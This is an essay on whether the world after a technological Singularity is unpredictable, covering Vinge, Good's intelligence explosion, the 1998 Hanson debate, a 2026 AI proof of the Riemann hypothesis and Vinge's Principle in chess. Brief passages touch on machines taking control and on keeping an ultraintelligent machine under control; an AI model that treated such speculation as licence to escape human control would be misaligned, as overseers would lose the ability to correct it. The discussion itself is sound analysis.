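# Why the world after a Singularity is hard to predict, and whether that shields Singularity claims from criticism

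## What the Singularity is and why it was named for a limit on prediction

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical transition that would begin with the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave it the name in the early 1980s. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a theory stops working, because he thought human foresight would stop working at this transition. People have so far done all the inventing, so anyone picturing the future could start from what people want and how they think. Vinge argued that this would no longer help once something smarter did the inventing.

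Many writers have since repeated that nobody can foresee the world after the Singularity, and some use this to deflect criticism of predictions about it. Whether this is justified depends on how much unpredictability the arguments support. Writers have also used the word "Singularity" for several different claims at once.

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term common, writes of "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many domains. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher critical of the book, notes that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. The vagueness matters little for arguments about prediction, because they mostly concern minds well past any plausible threshold.

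### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The usual reason for expecting superintelligence to follow from AI comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good described how machines might come to surpass us. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then paying many times more for one with that of a baby, and a little more again for a "baby Newton". Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an explosive development in science at that stage.

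The version that everyone quotes dates from 1965. In it Good reasons as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
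5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows fairly naturally from the definition. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it surpasses them at design, so it ought to be able to improve on their work. Step 4 also requires that improvements not get harder faster than the designers get smarter, a premise Good did not state. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI who accepts the argument, compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many further events each event sets off. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* more of similar size. The total is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.9, the process dies out after an average of ten improvements, counting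 the first. With *k* above 1, the total keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted in 1998 that the figure would stay high enough. He argued that designers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so a smarter engineer faces a harder task. For decades, computers had in effect made engineers much smarter without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Nothing in Good's argument rebuts this objection. His argument gives a decent reason to think that machine intelligence would not stop at the human level, but a much weaker reason to think that it would improve quickly after that.

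Part of the loop Good described, in which machines design better machines, is already happening. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. People still direct the work, and nobody has automated the whole loop.

None of Good's five steps concerns prediction, but he touched on it in the abstract of the same paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He guessed that the first such machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading systems. About the later machines, which other machines would design, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Although he would not guess how those later machines would work, he declared in the abstract's first sentence that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent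 machine early.

### From an unwritable story to an "opaque wall"

Gizmodo points out that Good never called his explosion a singularity. Vinge did, and he came to the idea through a problem in writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He expected that experimenters would try the link on chimpanzees first. His younger sister told him that the plot sounded dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote that part and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero". The chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Its hero, Norman, is connected to the United States government's files and is repeatedly overwhelmed by facts he did not ask for.

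Vinge never published the important story. When he once tried something like it, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with a letter saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story. The link raises Norman to about the human level, so a human author can write from inside his mind. The same link in a human head would produce thoughts that neither Vinge nor Campbell could supply. Still, a novelist's job is unusually demanding, because he must write out the character's actual plans and remarks, while a forecaster may only want to know roughly how things turn out.

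Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then in print in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the key passage from the *Omni* piece, and its entry for *Singularity* has no earlier example. Vinge predicted a change in the nature of intelligence that would be as impossible to see through as the centre of a black hole. After it, the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He also complained that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

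Vinge gave the fullest statement ten years later in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. It lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through very close links between people and computers, or through biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued for a break with the past by comparing humans with other animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals, and that people would then have to discard their old models. Science-fiction writers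 noticed the problem first, he wrote, because their work is to imagine in detail what technology might do, and more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon.

Vinge acknowledged John von Neumann as a predecessor. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only very fast, whereas he himself considered the superhuman mind essential to the Singularity. In a 2001 interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. Vinge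 thus gave a specific reason why prediction would fail, which critics can examine.

### What the metaphor implies

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or an equation is not well-behaved. The function 1/*x* is smooth everywhere except at *x* = 0, where it has no value, and its magnitude grows without bound as *x* approaches 0. Similarly, the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and most physicists take this as a sign that the theory does not apply there.

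Many readers therefore thought Vinge was predicting infinite progress. In 1998 he told his critics that he had meant "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated one is needed. He did not claim that anything would become infinite, and he called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the name. In slides for a talk to computer specialists, Vinge (2005) used the analogy with mathematics to mean a place where the rules change profoundly, and the analogy with physics to mean that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances were.

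These analogies support different conclusions. In the mathematical one, a simple model fails at some point, but a better model may succeed there, so the proper response is to look for one. A black hole is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from behind which no signal can reach an outside observer, and better models don't help the observer. Vinge's 1998 gloss fits the mathematical analogy and his "opaque wall" fits the black hole, but the word "singularity" gives no reason to prefer either.

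### Several claims under one name

By the 2000s people were using "Singularity" for ideas that had little to do with Vinge's. Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can say fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
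| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from most science fiction. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you must be at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and the process surges to superintelligence. |

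He names the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil as an advocate of accelerating change, Vinge as an advocate of the event horizon, and Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion. He adds that the event horizon is the original meaning of "Singularity".

Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is the sort of forecast that the strong event-horizon claim rules out. It also conflicts with the strong intelligence-explosion claim, under which progress would become much faster than the old trend. Smooth exponential curves, if they held, would be evidence against unpredictability, but readers who meet all these claims under one name can easily take evidence of rapid progress as evidence of unpredictability too. Bostrom avoids this problem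 in his book by setting aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the word "singularity".

He had tried to separate them sixteen years earlier, in an exchange that Hanson organised. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity seldom stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen people commented, but Good, Minsky and Dyson did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and an open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for using technology to extend human powers. Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, but he remarked that the most frequent criticism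 this time was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Bostrom's comment divided the concept into three claims: Verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates superhuman intelligence) and Unpredictability (there is a point beyond which we can foresee next to nothing). Vinge seemed to believe all three. But even if progress becomes extremely fast and superintelligence arrives, people might turn out to have foreseen a good deal of what follows. Bostrom regarded it as a purely verbal question whether this would mean that no Singularity had occurred or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Still, the possibility shows that Unpredictability is a further claim, which can be false when the other two are true. Unpredictability could also be true without Superintelligence, since on Vinge's reading of von Neumann, ordinary human progress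 might move the world beyond our understanding.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity, because it created "a mental block". This definition also makes "nobody can predict what follows a Singularity" true by definition and therefore uninformative. We would still have to ask whether the creation of superintelligence would be a Singularity in that sense. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes inherent unpredictability the fourth element of its definition, but then makes some rather general predictions: we can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have intentions beyond our present conception and to bring about profound change. It is clearer to use "Singularity" for the transition that superhuman intelligence would bring about, and to argue separately about how much anyone can foresee of what comes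 after.

### What it takes for a future to be predictable

To assess that argument, we need a standard for predictability, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented in 1998, proposed a sensible one. Few events are as close to certain as tomorrow's sunrise, so we usually call an event predictable if we think some outcomes are more probable than others. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. A future is therefore unpredictable only if nothing we know favours one course of events over another. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that about a world with dominant AI. Our predictions might be much less reliable, but we could at least work on excluding some possibilities.

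The test needs a repair, because equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone with no evidence might list two futures, human survival and human extinction, and give each a probability of one half. Someone else might split survival into three varieties and give each of the four futures a quarter, halving the probability of extinction without having learned anything. A better test is whether evidence gives us good reason to move away from our initial probabilities, whatever they were. By this test, predictability comes in degrees, and a forecast that shifts the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 may be useful.

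Nielsen added that understanding something does not imply being able to predict it. For example, a person can understand how a fair die works without being able to predict how it will land. Vinge mixes the two ideas. His phrases "beyond our understanding" and "less understandable" refer to comprehension, "less predictable" refers to forecasting, and "unknowable" could refer to either.

With Nielsen's standard in hand, it is possible to state the positions in dispute.

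*The strong unpredictability claim:* nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after the Singularity.

*The weak unpredictability claim:* that world is harder to understand and foresee than earlier futures were, though it is not wholly closed to us.

*The unpredictability defence:* a criticism of some prediction about the post-Singularity world fails, because nobody can foresee that world.

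Vinge has asserted both claims. He made the strong one in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, where he said the Singularity is so named because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." In 1998 he put his position more carefully, saying that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and thought it "still very credible". His intuition continued to favour the strong form, though he admitted he had no conclusive argument for it.

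In *Singularity*, a message to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the milder phrase hard to object to. He was less content by the 16th, after Vinge had repeated his two sentences and added that they left the form of the post-human environment unspecified. In an answer that Lorrey (1998) quotes, Hanson conceded that he had been wrong to expect a specific concept, since Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." That is a little harsh, because Vinge had given a reason for expecting the changes to be hard to understand. But it shows the drawback of retreating to the weak claim, which is easy to accept largely because it is so vague about how much harder prediction becomes.

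The defence is usually heard in conversation. Suppose someone predicts that superintelligent machines will give everybody unlimited wealth, and a critic replies that the machines would still have to find energy and land. The first person answers, "You can't know that, nobody can predict anything after the Singularity." Hanson complained in 1998 that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for even attempting such analysis. He quoted Anders Sandberg, another of the commenters, who had compared this response to ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans in turn. Vinge did not quite do that, but he answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so".

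## Can a less intelligent mind understand a more intelligent one?

Vinge based his view that foresight would fail on a comparison with animals. In *Singular Visionary*, the 1995 *Wired* interview, he called the rise of humans within the animal kingdom the closest analogy to the arrival of smarter machines. He liked to use the goldfish as his example. Summarising Vinge's case in 1998, Hanson wrote that people would be as "permanently clueless" about the world of superhuman minds as goldfish are about the human world. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) prints an interview from March 2008 in which Vinge, still using the example, remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

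Set out as an argument, the comparison runs as follows:

1. A goldfish cannot understand people.
2. Superhuman minds stand to people as people stand to goldfish.
3. So people cannot understand superhuman minds, or the world those minds would make.

The conclusion is about whether people could understand such a world, not whether they could forecast parts of it without understanding it. Both premises are less obvious than they sound. The first is true of only some of the things people do, and the second assumes that a superhuman mind would differ from ours in the same sort of way that ours differs from a goldfish's.

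### What an insect gets right about people

Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who wrote to the Extropians' list, questioned the first premise, using insects instead of goldfish. He pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything in our sense of the word. An insect's failure to understand people therefore tells us little, since it does not understand flowers either. For a fair comparison, Finney proposed replacing "understanding" with something insects do have, a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, escapes predators and rests when it needs to. Even if it works like a robot, its instincts must contain a fairly detailed model of its surroundings.

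Finney thought that, at its own level of detail, that model mostly works as well for people as for everything else. Butterflies flee from large animals, which is sensible because some of the people they meet do want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done even better and have long thrived around people. None of these insects knows anything about money or marriage, but those are outside the scope of their models. Finney concluded by analogy that we might reach some simple, correct conclusions about how superhuman minds will behave, even if their mental life is far beyond anything we can imagine.

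In replies to critics, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence at all, and might take it for another force of nature. That would put us in roughly the same position as the butterfly. We might still be able to predict some of what it does, as people could predict the seasons long before anyone could explain them.

However, Finney chose insects that had survived. Natural selection built their models over millions of years by killing the insects whose models were worse, and the models fail when people do something new. A cockroach's instinct for finding food leads it to poisoned bait. Vinge made a similar point to Orban about Stone Age hunters. He thought humans must have looked "preternaturally adaptable" to the local animals, because people could learn new ways to hunt much faster than natural selection could produce a new kind of predator.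 The prey's model of people could go from good to bad within a century. We are better placed than the prey because we can revise our models within a lifetime, but we might still be too slow if superhuman minds kept changing their methods.

The first premise is therefore safe only in a weaker form, that a goldfish cannot understand most of what people do. The argument then shows only that a great deal about superhuman minds would be beyond our understanding.

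### Whether the gap is one of degree

Hanson objected to the second premise. He questioned whether comprehension follows a single ranking of creatures by intelligence, in which no creature can understand another ranked much higher. He wrote that our best theories of language, logic and computation instead draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and restricted systems, which cannot. People became general systems when they acquired language, while goldfish are still restricted.

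Hanson argued that one mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. A goldfish cannot think abstractly, so it understands a dull person no better than it understands a genius. The size of the gap therefore does not explain its failure, and we cannot infer that we would fail to understand a mind as far above us as we are above a goldfish. People can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that we could not develop them ourselves or have them explained to us. He pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work.

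The theory of computation supports him up to a point. Turing showed in 1936 that one fairly simple machine can imitate any other computing machine step by step, given a description of it and enough time and memory. No known machine can compute anything that this one cannot, although many are much faster. So there is no sign of a second divide, above us, that would separate superhuman minds from us as language separates us from fish. Vinge did not rely on one either. He told another commenter, Damien Sullivan, that he did not expect superhumans to be able to compute effectively with infinite numbers, though such things no longer seemed to him "starkly impossible".

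The weak point in Hanson's argument is the word "eventually". Suppose a superhuman mind performs 10¹⁵ elementary operations per second, and a person with pencil and paper imitates them at one per second. Retracing one second of its thought would take about 32 million years. Even then, the person might have no idea what the thought was about, because someone can carry out the steps of a calculation without seeing the point of it. The argument removes one reason to believe that we couldn't understand superhuman minds, but it doesn't guarantee that a person could understand every explanation they could give.

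We could still understand some kinds of superhuman mind. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998, Vinge discussed uploading, the copying of a human brain into a computer. In its most conservative form, he wrote, uploading gives only "weak superhumanity", because the copies think faster but "would not become much greater within themselves." He illustrated the difference with a dog that thought very fast but still could not play chess. If a copy of your neighbour ran a thousand times faster, it could do years of work overnight, and you could still understand what it told you about it. The second premise could therefore hold at most for what Vinge called strong superhumanity, a mind that is better than ours and not just faster.

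Hanson also argued that humanity can handle more complexity than any one person can, since groups already understand things that none of their members does. Sullivan gave similar examples. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, or even Microsoft Excel, and he noted that a chief executive's decisions draw on far more prior processing than one person could hold in mind. But people can build an airliner only because engineers divide it into parts that a single team can understand, with fairly simple connections between them. A superhuman designer would not need to divide its work this way. If every part of its design depended on every other part, a thousand people who each understood a thousandth of it might not understand the whole between them.

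### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

Vinge fairly restated Hanson's objection that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He had no conclusive answer, and he admitted that several of his reasons for the contrary intuition depended on guesses about what superhumans would be like. He added that a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

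Vinge then described a superhuman that a person could fairly easily imagine. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of it, and we depend on the rest for much, including creativity. Marvin Minsky had pictured the mind as a society of many simpler agents. Vinge imagined a creature with a vastly more complicated society of agents and, at the top, one that makes decisions based on what the others produce. This top agent "might not appear to be much deeper than a human", and the creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

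If the agent at the top is roughly human, the levels below must produce results in a form that a roughly human mind can use, so people might be able to use them too. But the agent may trust its intuitions without knowing where they come from, as people often do. In that case it might not understand itself very well, and we would understand it only about as well as it did.

Hanson took Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", as giving up "unknowable", and he counted the remark about the self-aware part as a further concession. He granted that later technology might make possible styles of cognition radically different from ours. He thought Vinge's claim remained radical only in its timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to envision after a billion years of progress, but Vinge expected this within decades.

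Hanson was right about the logic, since anything merely less understandable than past advances is still partly understandable. But Vinge still believed the strong claim. After retiring from San Diego State University, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity." In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. He gave no new argument in either interview, and he could defend only the weak claim.

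Vinge thought the strong claim might cease to matter if the transition takes years. People may then become smarter along with their machines, which would make the unintelligibility "a moot point". He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything he said at a 1982 conference except the word "singularity". Moravec argued that the change would be smooth to someone taking part. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, "and it will be quite clear to me what's going on." This is a good reply for people who will be there, if they can keep up with the change, but it doesn't help those of us who want to understand that world now, with the minds we have.

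### Four ways of failing to understand

Much of this disagreement persists because "understand" covers several abilities, and a mind can have some without the others. One is grasping an idea when somebody explains it. Another is inventing the idea, which is much harder. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, but hardly any of them could have thought of it. A third is following something in full detail. An engineer can know why an airliner flies without following every rivet and line of software, and a clerk can check a long calculation line by line without knowing what it is for.

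The fourth ability is knowing what an experience is like. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom gave an example of how we might lack it. If we knew that the future would contain as much pleasure as the universe can hold, we would know what the minds in charge were aiming at but have no idea what such extreme bliss felt like. Bostrom accepted that, in this sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting much of their behaviour, and even of their thinking.

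A scenario that Vinge attached to his replies supports his point. He wrote it in 1996 for a science-fiction convention, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, which join into very large minds to work on a hard problem and later break up into smaller ones. He took the pattern partly from bacteria, which exchange genes across a very wide range of types, and partly from business corporations, whose knowledge often outlives them. The scenario is not hard to follow, but it is harder to understand what living without a persistent self would be like, and Vinge expected that prospect to frighten people.

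A goldfish can't invent a person's ideas, fully follow a person's thinking, know what a person's experiences are like or grasp an idea when a person explains it. A person faced with a strongly superhuman mind would probably lack the first three abilities too. Hanson's argument is strongest on the fourth, and that is enough to make the goldfish a poor comparison.

The ability to understand an explanation is less helpful to somebody who wants to picture the post-Singularity world in advance, because no superhuman mind is available to give one. An eighteenth-century doctor could have understood that germs cause disease if somebody had told him, but nobody could. Anyone thinking about the Singularity beforehand has to invent the relevant ideas unaided. A future can therefore be fairly easy for the people living in it to understand and still be very hard to imagine beforehand.

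### Mathematicians and proofs they did not write

Mathematics now provides a test case for these distinctions. In early September 2026, AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. A week later, on 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal had signed. They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or any attempt to isolate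 the new ideas.

The medallists feared that results would arrive faster than anyone could absorb them, and that the ideas would never become fully alive without "willing mathematicians" to develop them. They were describing a shortage of time and willingness, and did not claim that AI's ideas are beyond people in the way that human ideas are beyond goldfish.

Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, objected in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* to ranking understanding above problem-solving. He thinks that mathematicians range from those who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and that none of them has the wrong temperament. He agreed that people learn a lot from attempting a problem, whether or not they solve it. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He took the differences between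 successive cubes (0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on), then the differences between those differences, and reached a constant on the third round, 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. He found that repeating this process with *n*th powers always leads to a constant. He didn't prove the theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic of differences, he understood it much better for having found it himself. If AI does the inventing, people may grasp the results but understand them less well than their predecessors would have.

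A harder case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number at which the function equals zero has real part ½. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. It is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

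Nobody has followed this proof in full detail, and perhaps nobody will. Reading it for eight hours every day, at ten seconds a line, would take about sixteen years. But its length is a poor measure of how deep the thinking is. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the unreleased written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and the true figure was 60,000. Alpöge also said he would bet that most of it is unnecessary. Even before AI wrote any proofs, there were some that people failed to follow in full. The mathematician Timothy Nguyen, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which took people several decades and thousands of pages, more than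 any one mathematician can fully absorb.

People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but that does not mean they were incapable of it. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for twelve years without AI. According to *黎曼猜想一夜被"证明"两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Masullo's central idea is to measure functions in a deliberately coarse way that shows only the zeros inside a narrow vertical strip, and then to shrink the strip towards the line at ½. If the manuscript is correct, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI. People may also learn to appreciate something they failed to invent. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the AI proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a move by the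 program AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go that expert commentators at first suspected was a mistake and later admired.

Nobody has yet explained the main ideas of the AI proof, so it is still unclear whether people could grasp them. Alpöge released no paper in ordinary language. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that mathematicians should rethink what they want from a proof. An intelligible proof gives each reader reasons to believe the theorem without trusting anybody else, which a proof that only a machine can check cannot do. That is a real loss, but the theorem is still proved, and mathematicians can rely on it in further work without knowing why it holds, much as Finney's butterfly relies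 on its rule about large animals.

The lack of an explanation may well be temporary. Nguyen expects that it will take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces, which is Hanson's point about groups. In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. According to McBurnett, Tao wants mathematicians to care less about being first and more about digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

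Claude's lead over human mathematicians is also much smaller than the one Vinge had in mind. By Alpöge's account, Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end. If mathematicians turn the 17 million lines into something a graduate student can learn, that will be the best support so far for Hanson's position, at least for a gap of this size. If no one can say why the theorem is true after several decades of work, even with the best explanations AI systems can give, the goldfish comparison will look more apt than it does now.

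## Predicting the result without predicting the actions

The goldfish comparison is about understanding. A second argument is about prediction itself, and it is much more exact. Its usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997:

1. Suppose you could always say, without a machine's help, where Deep Blue would move.
2. You could then play at least as well as Deep Blue, by making the moves you predicted.
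3. You cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you cannot always say where it would move.

The argument is valid, and step 3 is true of nearly everybody. The entry *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, gives the general version, which is that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Vinge ran into the same difficulty with his unwritten story about a man linked to a computer.

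### How much the argument rules out

The word "always" matters in step 4. When Deep Blue has only one legal move, anyone can predict it, and when it can recapture a piece, most club players will guess that it does. If you predict each move correctly nine times out of ten, your chance of getting 40 in a row right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and against a strong opponent one serious mistake can lose the game. You could therefore predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still play far worse than it does. Vinge's Principle guarantees that a smarter agent will sometimes surprise you, but it doesn't specify how often.

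A reader of the Arbital entry objected that people could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. They could in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a second would need more than a thousand years to retrace three minutes of its search. The reader concluded that the principle holds only under a time limit, which seems right. But step 3 also holds only under a time limit, since a person with a thousand years for each move could play as well as Deep Blue by the same method.

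The principle applies to people predicting without machines, because somebody with a second copy of Deep Blue could give it the same position and see what it does. Running a copy may also be useful with more powerful systems, but it works only if you know what situation the system will face. Arbital points out that people must approve the design of a new agent without knowing exactly what it will observe, what state it will be in or what it will do.

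None of this supports the strong unpredictability claim. In the strong event-horizon argument, as Yudkowsky set it out, you cannot know where Deep Blue would play unless you play at its level, and "thus" the future after superhuman intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". This conclusion doesn't follow from a premise about exact actions unless we add that nobody can predict the result of a series of actions without predicting the actions themselves. That added premise is false, because someone playing a much better opponent can predict that they will lose without predicting the opponent's moves.

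### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what you should expect if you believe Kasparov is a brilliant chess player but can't foresee his moves. Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only pick whatever looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of possible final positions, but it is still a real prediction because a loss or a draw would refute it.

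In the essay's other example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction you have no idea whether he will turn left, turn right or go straight on, yet you are confident that you will arrive. You would be just as confident if he lived in another part of town and had to take different roads.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a capable agent will do but fairly sure of the result it will bring about. You can even become surer of the result as you become less sure of the actions. For example, the stronger you believe a chess program to be, the surer you are that it will win and the less sure you are of its next move.

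You can be much more confident about a result than about the actions that lead to it. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves on each turn and you give each a probability of 5%. You would be well calibrated, meaning that things you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time, even if you knew nothing about chess. Your chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be 1 in 20⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵². Even a much better forecaster, with a 50% chance of guessing each move, would get all 40 right only about once in a trillion games.

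To forecast the result, you can use the ratings that chess players earn from their past games. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap *d* | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
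| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

With a rating gap of 800 points, the stronger player should score about 99 points in 100 games. The formula uses no information about openings, tactics or particular moves.

A single Elo rating leaves out some differences in skill between chess players. In *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, apriiori (2025) quotes a story in which a character called Tessa describes a rating gap as many small differences in skill, "not perfectly aligned", that mostly favor the same player in the positions the two are likely to reach. The weaker player may be better at some kinds of endgame. When the gap is large, this hardly affects the forecast, because the stronger player still plays better in most of the positions that arise.

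When the gap in skill is small, the result is hard to predict too. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, a score of 58%, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a gap of only about 60 rating points. Before that match, a sensible observer would have been unsure of both the moves and the winner. So we should expect to be most confident about results when an agent is far more capable than its opponents, which is also when we are worst at predicting its actions.

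### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

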